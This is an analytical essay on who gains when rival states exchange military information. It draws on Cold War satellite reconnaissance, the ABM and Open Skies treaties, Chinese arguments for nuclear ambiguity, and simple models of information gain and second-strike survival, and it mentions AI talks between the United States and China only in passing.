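# Unequal intelligence capabilities and who gains when rivals disclose: from nuclear forces to AI

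## What states can learn about each other without being told

Disclosure is information that a state deliberately gives a rival, by declaration, data exchange, notice or access. Under several treaties, for example, Washington and Moscow exchanged the numbers, types and locations of the nuclear forces that those treaties limited, then sent inspectors to check. Such an exchange usually looks equal because each side hands over the same categories of data, but its effects may be very unequal. If one side has spent years photographing the other from orbit, and the other has few satellites, the first already knows most of what it is told, while the second learns things it did not know.

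Nuclear arms control has long raised the question of who gains when rivals exchange information, and artificial intelligence (AI) now raises it again. The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Remarks by the US Treasury Secretary in Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) suggest that the two countries may exchange practices for testing advanced models.

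### What the sensors record

What a state can find out alone depends largely on its national technical means (NTM), the remote sensors, chiefly satellites, radars and signals interception, that it can use to watch another state without that state's cooperation. *Arms control and satellites*, a history in The Space Review that draws on declassified files of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites), reports that by 1972 Washington and Moscow had both flown such satellites for over a decade but would not discuss them in public. The negotiators of that year's arms agreements used a vague phrase so that they could write about the satellites without admitting that they existed. The term covers more than satellite photography. Breckinridge, in *Technical Collection*, takes the "technical means" of a later agreement, SALT II, to include signals intelligence,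 meaning information from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions.

Imaging satellites photograph whatever is in the open, and an analyst with enough of these pictures can count silos, submarines and bombers. In the 1960s, the United States used Corona satellites to photograph large areas at low resolution, which was still good enough to pick out a building, a submarine, an aircraft or a tank. Gambit satellites then took close-up pictures of a small number of targets, and analysts used these to work out details such as a missile's range or a bomber's load. The film fell back to Earth in capsules, and days could pass before anyone in Washington saw it.

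In 1970 the United States launched the first of a series of satellites with infrared sensors that detect and locate the hot exhaust of a rocket. They show when and where a rocket was launched, which gives some warning of an attack, but they provide no information about a missile that stays in its silo. Radars on land and on ships can measure the path and speed of a missile in flight, which is why states point them at each other's test ranges.

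Signals interception works on whatever the other side transmits. A missile under test radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. A listener who captures the telemetry can estimate how well the missile flies and how heavy a load it can carry. A radar has to transmit to work, so an eavesdropper can locate it and tell a new type from an old one. In November 1970 an NRO contractor, Electromagnetic Systems Laboratories, worked out what photography and interception would each contribute to watching Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the interceptors and radars meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Photographs would show new launch sites first, while interception would be better at detecting improvements in quality, such as new radars and new ways of operating them.

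None of these instruments records what lies under a roof or inside a casing. A photograph of a missile looks the same whether the missile carries one warhead or several. American officials faced this problem in October 1969, when they were considering a ban on testing missiles that release several warheads at separate targets. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reviewed everything an observer could measure as objects separated in space: the time and place of release, drag, weight and propulsion. None of these measurements would reliably distinguish a warhead test from the release of film capsules by American reconnaissance satellites.

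Purpose is about as hard to photograph. In 1972 Allen, by then a general, worried that the Soviet Union could develop an ABM interceptor under cover of an ordinary anti-aircraft missile. The Soviets could withhold telemetry without giving Washington grounds for protest, since operational tests of anti-aircraft missiles often did without it. He also noted that Soviet crews had successfully controlled the emissions of one air-defence radar, which shows that a disciplined opponent can limit what an eavesdropper learns simply by transmitting less. Sensors can't record a plan either, unless someone discusses it over a line that the other side intercepts.

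NRO officers thought the diplomats expected too much of its satellites. One wrote that the office's representative in the talks needed to "temper the optimism" about them. The warning deserves some weight because these officers knew the systems best and were arguing against their own reputation, though much of the record is still classified.

### The rule of 1972

Satellites had some legal footing before any arms treaty between the superpowers mentioned them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the United States accepted the obligations in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 to gain the right to orbit reconnaissance satellites over other countries without their permission. That right is of limited use, however, if the country below may blind the satellites' cameras or cover its missile silos.

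The ABM Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), dealt with that. It restricted each superpower's defences against ballistic missiles. Under Article XII, each party was to check compliance using the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", within the limits of international law. Each also undertook not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment that would impede verification by them. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the same time and whose text Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, contains the same undertakings. In the letter that sent both agreements to the President, the State Department (1972) explained that the ban on interference would, for example, prohibit interfering with a satellite in orbit that was checking compliance.

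American negotiators wanted to add a statement for the record that current practices with NTM need not change, and the Soviet delegation agreed to stay silent when they read it out. In February 1972 the Soviets withdrew that promise and said that Article XII was adequate by itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that existing practices were legal, while the CIA and the State Department wanted no formal statement at all. An NRO officer recorded the worry that, without one, Moscow might some day challenge American satellites or listening stations in other countries. But the NRO also wanted the US government never to say outright that it operated spy satellites. It got its wish, and the treaty does not mention them.

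Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with setting the precedent of explicitly accepting national technical means (NTM) of verification and banning interference with them. The treaty was in force from October 1972 until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

The rule banned deliberate concealment only where it impeded checks on the treaty's own provisions, and it exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a factory that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. Whether building a weapon that could destroy satellites counted as interference remained open for decades. Article XII gave each party the same right to monitor the other with the means "at its disposal", so how much a party gained depended on what it could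 spend on monitoring. NRO planners estimated that, in the worst case, monitoring would take six launches a year instead of four for each of its two main photographic satellites, at an extra $96 million for one type and $48 million for the other. Both signatories could afford their own satellites in 1972, but a poorer state under an identical clause would have agreed not to hide from its rival's satellites and received very little in return.

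### Watching, telling and checking

A state using national technical means (NTM) chooses what to observe, while the observed state chooses what to disclose. The ABM Treaty provided for both. Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which either side could volunteer information to build confidence in its compliance. As the State Department described the process, one party would raise a doubt based on its NTM, and the other would supply information to resolve it.

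Something similar had already happened in the negotiations. Some American defence technologists feared that the Soviet Union could turn its SA-5 anti-aircraft missile into an ABM interceptor. CIA analysts had long thought the idea senseless, but their photographs and intercepts left enough unknown that the argument continued. In June 1970, after some evasion, a Soviet official told the Americans that such an upgrade would mean replacing virtually every component of the system. Sayre Stevens, a CIA official who was at the US embassy in Austria during the talks, thought this largely settled the matter, though not completely, and Allen's memo two years later shows that some doubt remained. The statement was of some use to officials who had not been persuaded, but almost none to the CIA, which already believed it.

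A state that receives a declaration must still decide whether to believe it. Verification means checking a declaration or commitment by national technical means (NTM), inspection or technical proof. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes agreements that Washington and Moscow checked with satellites alone (and presumably spies) from those under which each also reported its treaty-limited weapons and let the other inspect them. Inspection combines disclosure with checking, because the host reveals something by admitting inspectors, who then check what it has already declared.

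A declaration covers only what the declaring state chooses to include. The international inspection system under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most states not to acquire nuclear weapons, at first focused on facilities that governments had declared, and Baker recounts that it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Inspectors looking for secret sites now rely on tips from national intelligence agencies, so some of the checking has gone back to the states with the best sensors.

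Espionage, meaning the use of human agents and theft, also needs no consent, but it falls outside national technical means (NTM) because it does not rely on remote sensors. Spies can obtain things a satellite cannot, such as a document from inside a building. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the most successful arms limits between the two world wars covered only the building of capital ships, the largest warships, because governments could verify those limits by espionage, without inspectors.

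States can also learn about rivals from open sources such as newspapers, budgets, company reports and scientific papers. These are not disclosure in the strict sense, because they are written for the public, but they can inform a rival just as disclosure does. In November 1970, the first satellite of the Defense Support Program, an American missile-warning system, went into the wrong orbit. Most of the programme was secret, but word of the error leaked, and the leak had some effect on the arms talks.

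### Two quantities

Suppose two neighbours who have quarrelled agree to tell each other when they will be away. Anna can see Ben's drive from her kitchen window, but Ben can see only her hedge. Anna has noticed that his car is gone for the first half of every August, so she learns almost nothing from his dates, while hers are news to him. Information gain is how much a disclosure adds to what the receiver already knew, and Ben gains more than Anna does. But suppose Ben also mentions that his back door does not lock. This adds only a little to what Anna knows about him, but it would let her into his house. Exposure cost is the harm that a receiver can do to the discloser with what it has learned.

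Most of the dispute about mutual disclosure concerns how much the receiver learns and how useful that information is, which need not rise or fall together. A well-informed receiver may learn only one new fact, but that fact may make the rest of what it knows usable. Disclosing a fact the receiver already knows for certain does the discloser no further harm. If the receiver has only guessed the fact, though, confirmation could be very valuable to a planner choosing targets.

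Inspections can also harm a state that isn't cheating. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive international inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, rather than to hide weapons. They call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also reveal weaknesses that an enemy can use. In the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, Vaynman likewise warns that information gathered to monitor an agreement may also reveal targets and other capabilities.

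Their model gives both quantities a rough mathematical form, under other names. State A wants to know whether state B is secretly arming. If B stays closed, A detects the arming in any one period with probability τc, using spies, intercepts and overhead imagery. If B opens up, by reporting, admitting inspectors or allowing overflights, the probability rises to τo. The information gain is roughly τo minus τc. Opening up can also worsen B's prospects in a war or an arms race. If B expects a conflict to be worth Wc to it when closed and Wo when open, the exposure cost is roughly Wc minus Wo, which the model assumes is never negative.

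In the model, an agreement can also hold without disclosure. Suppose B's secret programme succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and success is immediately obvious to everyone. If B discloses nothing and its rival detects a hidden programme with probability τc, B's cheating comes to light with probability λ + τc(1 − λ). For illustration, if λ is 10 per cent, a rival that detects half of all hidden programmes will find B out 55 per cent of the time, and one that detects nine in ten will do so 91 per cent of the time. The agreement can hold if this probability, multiplied by B's loss once caught and discounted for the delay, is at least as large as B's expected gain from cheating. Better NTM therefore make disclosure less necessary, and Coe and Vaynman report that most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself.

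The model assumes A is uncertain about only one thing, whether B is arming, but a real declaration contains hundreds of facts. Some are useful for checking compliance, some for aiming missiles, and many for both. People can therefore agree on how the mechanism works and still disagree about who gains.

Some argue that mutual disclosure favours the weaker side because the side with better satellites and interception already knows most of what it would receive. Chinese strategists have long argued the reverse, that openness endangers a weaker force because it survives partly by keeping its location and size from its rival. A third argument is that a country whose companies, legislature and press publish freely has already disclosed much of its information before talks begin, so an equal exchange from then on requires too little of the closed country.

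## The argument that the stronger side learns little from mutual disclosure

People who think mutual disclosure favours the weaker side usually give their reason in a sentence about satellites. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The stronger side's sensors already show it most of what the weaker side would declare.
- A declaration adds only what the receiver did not know.
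- The weaker side's sensors show it much less of what the stronger side would declare.
- So if both sides declare the same things, the weaker side learns more.

A declaration adds only what the receiver did not already know, which is close to a definition of information gain. Whether the stronger side therefore learns little depends on its sensors and on the secret in question. The argument may hold for missile silos but not for what is inside them.

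### An example with numbers

Suppose two rivals agree to tell each other how many missile launchers they have. The stronger side has been counting by satellite and knows the weaker side's number to within 10. The weaker side has few satellites and knows the stronger side's number only to within 150. After the exchange, each knows the other's number to within 5.

A side gains one bit of information each time it halves its range of possible answers, if it thinks every answer in the range is equally likely. The stronger side's range shrinks from 10 to 5, a gain of 1 bit. The weaker side's range shrinks from 150 to 5, a factor of 30, which is a gain of about 4.9 bits (log₂ 30). Both sides made the same promise, but the weaker side gained almost five times as much information from it.

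The ratio depends on what the two sides agree to declare. Suppose they also declare how many warheads their missiles carry, which a photograph does not show. Each side has one type of missile, and its rival thinks any number of warheads from one to eight equally likely, so learning the true number gives either side 3 bits. The stronger side now gains 4 bits in total and the weaker side 7.9, so the weaker side gains about twice as much instead of five times as much. If they exchanged only facts that no satellite can record, the gains might be about equal.

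The figure of 4.9 bits is also an upper limit, because it holds only if the weaker side believes its rival's declaration. The stronger side can check a declaration against its own photographs and would notice an error of much more than 10 launchers, but the weaker side could not detect a lie of 100. A state with poor sensors therefore needs inspections more than a state with good ones.

### The Open Skies Treaty

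The best-documented dispute of this kind is the American one over the Treaty on Open Skies. The United States, Canada and 22 European nations signed the treaty in March 1992, agreeing to let one another fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over their whole territory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), President Eisenhower had proposed something similar in 1955, and Moscow refused, partly because it believed that the United States had more to gain. The treaty came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

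Under the Treaty on Open Skies, a state gave 72 hours' notice before arriving in the host country for a flight, then presented a plan of its route and altitude. The host could ask for changes because of weather or safety, but it could not close off any area, including military bases. The notice did give it time to stop a sensitive exercise before the aircraft came. Host officials flew on board, both countries received the pictures, and any other member could buy a copy. According to Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia (jointly with Belarus) and the United States each had a quota of 42 flights a year, and every other member had 12 or fewer.

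The treaty also limited the sensors' ground resolution to 30 centimetres for photographs and video, 50 centimetres for infrared and 3 metres for radar, according to Woolf's testimony to Congress, *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (2019). The sensors had to use technology that any member could buy.

When the US Senate held hearings on the Open Skies Treaty in September 1992, officials and outside experts broadly agreed that the flights would tell the United States little it did not already know. They thought much the same about Russia, since both countries had good reconnaissance satellites. They expected the large gains to go to countries with no satellites. Ambassador John Hawes, who represented the United States at the Open Skies talks, told senators that his country would be "a major indirect beneficiary" when those countries knew more and felt safer. Some senators worried about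 what the flights over America would show to members without satellites, and to outsiders through leaks, rather than to Russia, which could already photograph the United States from orbit.

The American officials who negotiated the treaty had already accepted that the country with the best satellites would learn little from it, and they recommended signing it.

### The dispute over the flights

By 2015 some American officials saw Russia as the weaker side and thought its gains were hurting the United States. That February a congressman asked Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, how Russia was using its flights over the United States. Stewart said he was "very concerned" and would love to discuss it in a closed hearing, the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015).

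Stewart spoke more freely a year later, after Russia had asked to fly over America with digital cameras in place of film. The House Armed Services Committee's *World Wide Threats* (2017) gives the transcript of the March 2016 hearing. Congressman Michael Turner raised the subject of satellites, saying that Russia "does get more because of our space assets", meaning that American satellites already gave clearer pictures than the flights could. Stewart compared film to old Polaroids and the new sensors to high-definition video, and said the digital cameras would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence on critical infrastructure, bases, ports, all of our facilities". He thought this was "a significant advantage", although he granted that both countries could use the same techniques. He also said he would love to have such intelligence himself. This fits badly with the idea that American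 flights could collect nothing new, though Stewart did not explain what he lacked.

Senator Tom Cotton made the satellite argument at a 2017 hearing, when he asked General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether Russia got more from the flights than the United States did, given the size and quality of the two countries' satellite fleets. Dunford said that the argument had been made and was "compelling to me", according to the transcript in the Washington Free Beacon's *Dunford*. But he also said that on balance it would be best to keep the treaty, provided that Russia complied with it.

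In October 2019 Senators Tom Cotton and Ted Cruz introduced a resolution calling for withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty (Congressional Record 2019). They wrote that, because of technology it had developed, the United States "does not gain significant additional intelligence" from the treaty. They also argued that Russia was using the flights to photograph Washington and New York, and that participation was costing the United States hundreds of millions of dollars. Their further complaint that Russia had restricted American flights is slightly at odds with the claim that the United States learned little from them, although a broken rule can matter even when little intelligence is lost.

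American officers disagreed about how much Russia gained from the flights. The Federation of American Scientists compared two officers' answers to a congressman's written question. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, warned that Russia could keep the raw data and sharpen the pictures beyond the treaty's limit. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's submarine missile programme, said that the pictures were about as good as those from commercial satellites, and that Russia's information from them was "of only incremental value" alongside its other sources. If Benedict was right, the flights gave little to either of the two big powers, as the experts of 1992 had expected.

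Commercial satellites complicated the case for the treaty. Some analysts argued that Russia could buy commercial images at least as sharp as those it took on its flights. But when critics said that European allies could buy the same images and so didn't need the flights, supporters replied that commercial satellites did not cover enough of the right places. Both arguments can be partly true, because Russia had its own satellites to fill the gaps and most of the allies did not. Still, the flights became less useful to everyone as commercial images improved.

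Defenders had a stronger answer to Stewart's complaint about cameras. Brookings noted that members had been discussing the move to digital sensors for a decade and that American officials had a large role in certifying them. The Stimson Center pointed out that the United States lagged Russia in installing them. In 2019 the American aircraft were nearly 60 years old and still used film, and in 2017 they completed only 64 per cent of their scheduled flights over Russia, according to Woolf. Part of the advantage that worried Stewart therefore came from American delay in buying new cameras, which Congress could have fixed without changing the treaty.

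The other main reply was that the flights benefited allies. The Congressional Research Service quotes George Shultz, a former secretary of state, as saying that for members without satellites the flights were "their only means of alleviating security concerns through timely overhead imagery". On this view, Cotton could still be right that Russia gained more than the United States, but the calculation should also include how much Washington valued the gains of the 30 or so other countries, most of them American allies.

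### Both countries leave

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020, citing Russian non-compliance, and it took effect that November. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It had also barred flights within 10 kilometres of two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in September 2019 it had refused an American and Canadian flight, as the Arms Control Association recorded in *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*.

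Pompeo also alleged that Moscow appeared to be using the pictures to help aim precision weapons at critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. When reporters asked for details, Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said he could not give any. He added that such use was "not a violation per se", according to the Arms Control Association.

The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the US government had accepted Cotton's argument. Republican lawmakers who supported the decision did make that argument, and Good Morning America reported their view that Russia had gained more from the treaty and that American satellites could keep watching without it. Pompeo came closest to making it when he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the United States would probably have left long before if its allies had not valued the treaty. He seems to have thought the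 direct benefit to the United States was small.

Before the American exit, sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers, including a former head of Russian foreign intelligence, warned that Russia would still be able to watch American forces in Europe while the United States would lose its flights over Russia. Russia did redirect to Europe the flights it had made over the United States, as Davis describes. It also demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to close off areas with American bases and to share the pictures only with other members.

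Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum that followed, and in January 2021 Russia began to withdraw. Moscow complained that the American withdrawal had "seriously upset the balance of interests", as Rammer reported in *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (2021). In May the Biden administration declined to rejoin, and on 7 June Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia from the treaty.

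It is hard to tell from Russia's behaviour how much the flights were worth. If pictures of Russia had been useless to the United States, which had its own satellites, Moscow would have had little reason to stop American allies from passing them on. But Moscow may have wanted a grievance that would justify leaving. Its exit also suggests that it did not consider the treaty a great bargain by then, when it could no longer photograph American territory but would still have had to admit flights by America's allies.

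### One premise, opposite advice

Recommending for or against disclosure requires a judgment about what the gains are worth, not just the knowledge that the weaker side will learn more. People trade even though trade usually benefits one party more than the other.

Cruz and Cotton added that Russian gains were American losses, because Russia could use the pictures against the United States. If so, the stronger side should refuse. Hawes had started from the same estimate of what the United States would learn, but added that it would benefit when nervous European countries could see for themselves what their neighbours' armies were doing. By that reasoning, the stronger side should sign, and may even want the other members to learn as much as possible. The two views disagree about what the other members will do with the information, which can't be settled by counting satellites.

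The weaker side can use the same premise to argue for disclosure. If its rival already knows nearly everything the weaker side would declare, declaring it gives away little. In the launcher example, the weaker side gives up 1 bit and receives 4.9, so it should accept the offer and perhaps ask for it first.

A weaker state may refuse mutual disclosure for reasons unrelated to what the exchange would reveal, such as a habit of secrecy or a wish to get something in return for agreeing. But it may also refuse because it thinks the stronger side knows less than it claims, or that the little the stronger side doesn't know would let it do serious harm. Persistent refusal is therefore some evidence that the stronger side has something to learn.

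A stronger side that dislikes the terms can also ask for facts that its satellites cannot supply, such as the number of warheads on each missile, and offer something of similar value in return. The weaker side will probably resist giving up secrets it has managed to keep, but the two would then be bargaining over which facts to exchange.

### What the stronger side still gains

The stronger side does gain from an exchange, though its gains are easy to miss if one counts only new facts. Some supporters of withdrawal went from saying that the United States learns less to saying that it learns nothing.

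Confirmation can be valuable when a decision depends on it. Suppose a treaty allows the weaker side 100 launchers, and the stronger side estimates that it has 95, give or take 10. The true number could be as high as 105, so the stronger side does not know whether its rival is cheating. After an exchange and a few checks, it estimates 92, give or take 5, which puts the whole range under the limit. It has gained only one bit, but it now knows that its rival is complying. Suppose also that the weaker side had estimated its rival's force at 1,400, give or take 150, under a limit of 1,600. The weaker side gains 4.9 bits from the exchange, but it already knew that its rival was complying. The number of bits measures how far a receiver's uncertainty shrinks, and does not show whether that uncertainty mattered to a decision.

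A declaration also gives analysts a baseline, a list of what existed and where on a given date. When they later find a launcher at a place not on the list, they know at once to ask about it. Without the list, they would first have to work out whether the launcher was new or whether they had missed it before.

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) proposed a way for the United States and Russia to use modern satellites to keep limits on their long-range nuclear forces without inspectors. Satellites would do most of the counting, but Morić and Korda still wanted both governments to resume exchanging data and notices. They warned that the two countries would lose still more insight into each other's forces once New START, the last treaty limiting those forces, ran out in February 2026. Morić and Korda favour arms control, but their technical proposals also give a concrete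 reason for exchanging data. A satellite can count silos, but it can't tell whether a silo holds a missile unless the owner opens the door as the satellite passes. Even if the owner also uncovered the tip of the missile so that the satellite could count the re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads through the atmosphere, some might be decoys, so the count would only be an upper limit on the number of warheads.

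Disclosure can also make monitoring cheaper. A state with a list of sites to check does not need to search a whole country by satellite, and Morić and Korda suggest painting codes on mobile launchers and bombers to help satellites tell them apart. Open Skies, by contrast, required the United States to maintain two old aeroplanes to photograph a country that its satellites were already photographing. Savings are most likely when a state can use a declaration to decide where to point sensors that it is paying for anyway.

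The best-supported gain from disclosure is that it gives a government facts it can mention in public. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on how new technology affects arms control, cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that states hesitate to reveal that they have caught someone cheating if this would show how good their intelligence is. A satellite photograph that proves cheating may therefore stay secret.

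Members of the Open Skies Treaty could share the pictures from its flights and had reason to trust them, because they all knew when, where and how the crew had taken each one, and certified equipment guarded against later changes. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the chairmen of two House committees objected to the American withdrawal partly for this reason, calling what the flights produced "concrete, shareable, unclassified". In 2014, when Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, the United States and other members flew along the Ukrainian side of the border at Ukraine's invitation to observe them. They did so again in December 2018, after Russia had attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. American satellites had very probably already seen the troops in 2014, so that year's flight may have added almost nothing to what the CIA knew, but it gave the members pictures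 they could show one another and discuss.

The treaty's critics faced the same obstacle. Stewart wanted a closed hearing, Ford could not go into details, and Cruz and Cotton asked the government in their resolution to declassify what it knew about Russian misuse of the flights. The critics may well have had good evidence that the pictures were helping Russian planners, but the public never saw enough of it to judge.

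The United States also kept flying, even though the flights supposedly told it nothing. It flew nearly three times as many missions over Russia as Russia flew over America, according to the Congressional Research Service, and *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on U.S. Withdrawal* counts more than 500 further flights by other members. Early in 2020 Vayl Oxford, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Congress that American crews had started flying over parts of Russia where they had never been. He thought the United States might not have used the treaty as it should have over the previous 20 years, according to Code and Dagger. Some of the flights may have been made out of habit, and some as a favour to allies who came along, but it looks as though the government was learning a little from them.

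## The Chinese argument that disclosure endangers the weaker side

China spent decades as a much weaker nuclear power than the United States or Russia, and it mostly kept quiet about its weapons, although a weaker state should be glad to agree to mutual disclosure if its stronger rival learns little from it. *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003) reported that the public knew far less about China's nuclear weapons than about those of the other four recognised nuclear states. The report came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that had dealt with Chinese arms-control experts for over a decade. China's closed political system explained part of this secrecy, but its security planners had also chosen to leave rivals in doubt because they thought doubt would deter an attack.

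### Openness helps the strong

*China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (Kardon, 2010) collects statements on the subject by Chinese officers, officials and newspapers. In 2007 the state-run China Daily published the argument that weaker states keep their transparency low "to protect themselves, by being ambiguous rather than specific". Two years later Lu Yin, a researcher at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), said that "transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence," and that stronger countries use it to press or even bully weak ones.

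The argument is that an army that would win a war can deter its enemies by showing its strength. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard PLA text of 2005, recommends military reviews, joint exercises and visits for this purpose. If an army that would lose did the same, its enemies would learn that they could safely attack or threaten it. Major General Luo Yuan of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences said in 2009 that China practised transparency through exercises and parades, while the United States practised it through wars.

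Zhu Mingzhuan and Bo Yan made a more careful case in a paper for a workshop that the Union of Concerned Scientists held with Chinese and Western experts. They conceded that China disclosed relatively little about its weapons and operations, but argued that a weaker state depends on ambiguity because, if it disclosed its weaknesses in detail, a stronger rival would take unfair advantage of them.

Lu worried mainly that a stronger state that knows it would win can demand more in bargaining. Zhu and Bo's concern was closer to whether a weak state's forces would survive a war. Their point is harder to answer, because a state can tolerate being thought weak much more easily than losing its weapons in a surprise attack.

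### Intentions before numbers

Chinese officials argue that transparency should begin with a state's intentions and policies, and that China has been open about both. Zhu and Bo thought it more dangerous for states to misjudge each other's intentions than each other's arsenals, and argued that Chinese leaders had made their intentions clear since 1949.

The Chinese government still takes this position. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, says each state should adopt nuclear transparency voluntarily and according to its own conditions and security interests. It adds that transparency of intentions and policies has "the most practical significance" in the present international situation. Its main example is China's promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, which it calls "the most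 practical measure of transparency". It also lists twelve earlier white papers on defence and arms control, and some confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps to keep rivals from misreading each other. In September 2024, for instance, China warned other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. But the nuclear chapter does not give the number of China's warheads or launchers.

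Many Western analysts regard the no-first-use promise as propaganda. A state that secretly planned to strike first would make the same promise, so the promise is weak evidence of a state's intentions. Zhu and Bo replied that a state caught lying ruins its reputation and harms its own interests. This is a reason to take the promise somewhat seriously in peacetime, though a government that expected to win a nuclear war would probably care less about its reputation.

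The Union of Concerned Scientists suggested that outsiders could check a declared intention by spending time with the people who would have to carry it out. A rival's officers could visit military academies, bases and political conferences to see whether what people there did and thought matched the official position. Such visits are also a form of disclosure, but they would reveal little about where the missiles are.

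Numbers can also be evidence of intentions. A state with a few hundred warheads could not hope to disarm one with thousands, so a believable count would support China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first better than repeating the promise does. But the promise also gives China a stronger reason to hide its weapons than a state prepared to fire first would have, because weapons kept only for retaliation must be able to survive an attack.

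### Twenty launchers

A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A small one can deter a much larger power as long as that power can't be confident of destroying all of it. Few governments would start a nuclear war to gain some advantage if they thought they might lose even one city in return.

Suppose a weaker state has 20 mobile launchers, which drive around and hide, and its rival destroys every launcher it finds. If the rival finds each one with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all 20 with probability p²⁰, so at least one survives with probability 1 − p²⁰.

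| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.999999 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

If the rival has a 0.70 chance of finding each launcher, it finds 14 of the 20 on average, but an attack would be hopeless because the chance of destroying them all is less than one in a thousand. If the weaker state then discloses something, perhaps the location of its garages, the chance of finding each launcher might rise to 0.95. The rival would find only five more launchers on average, but its chance of destroying all of them would rise to 36 per cent, about 450 times what it was.

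By the same arithmetic, an equal exchange would harm the stronger side less. If it had 200 launchers and disclosed enough for its rival to find each with probability 0.95, about ten would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be roughly 1 in 28,000. The weaker side gained more information in the earlier launcher example, but it could still end up worse off if what it disclosed helped an enemy destroy its force.

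These figures make a small force look safer than it would be. They assume that finding one launcher does not help a rival find the next, but a rival that worked out how the crews hide, or read their radio traffic, might find them all at once. If the launchers were either all found or all missed, the chance of any surviving would be only 0.30 even when p was 0.70. The figures also leave out missile defences. If each surviving missile had an even chance of getting past them, the chance that at least one got through would be 0.96 before the disclosure and 0.40 after it. The Chinese government complains at length about American missile defences in its 2025 white paper.

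Declaring even just the number of launchers can matter. An attacker that has found 19 launchers can't tell whether there are more. If its rival truthfully declares 19, the attacker knows it has found them all, but if the rival truthfully declares 60, the attacker knows it would miss 41. A state with many hidden launchers therefore has a reason to declare its total, and a state with few has a reason to say nothing. But a rival that reasons this way may take silence as a sign of weakness.

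### When no agreement will satisfy both sides

The example assumes that the weaker state can choose whether to disclose. An arms agreement may require it to let the other side check its compliance, and Coe and Vaynman work out when this requirement makes agreement impossible.

An agreement in their model has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that state A must be likely enough to catch state B arming in secret. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much from monitoring that it would do better to attack or outbuild B than to keep the agreement. If monitoring has to catch at least 70 per cent of B's cheating for A to trust B, but B can't safely allow monitoring that catches more than 50 per cent, there is no agreement that both will keep.

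An invented example shows where the upper limit comes from. Suppose that peace from the next period onwards is worth 9 to the two states together. B could shut out the monitors and start arming, which would be worth 2.8 to it. A's prospects in a war or an arms race are worth 4.5 while B is closed. If monitoring raises that to 5.5, the two states' payoffs from breaking the agreement total 8.3, so the 9 can be divided so that each prefers to keep it. If monitoring raises A's prospects to 7, the payoffs from breaking it total 9.8, and no division of the 9 would keep both states in the agreement. B can foresee this and will refuse to open up.

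B may refuse monitoring even if it never meant to cheat, because A can't credibly promise not to use what it learns. Both states would then pay for an arms race that neither wanted. Coe and Vaynman show that if A learned nothing from monitoring that would help it fight, the two sides could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could open up until A was sure of catching any cheating.

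Zhu and Bo made a similar argument, and it is not unique to China or to nuclear weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed to verify a general limit on arms because it feared they would expose weaknesses in its forces. France insisted on inspections because without them it could not be sure that Germany was staying weaker.

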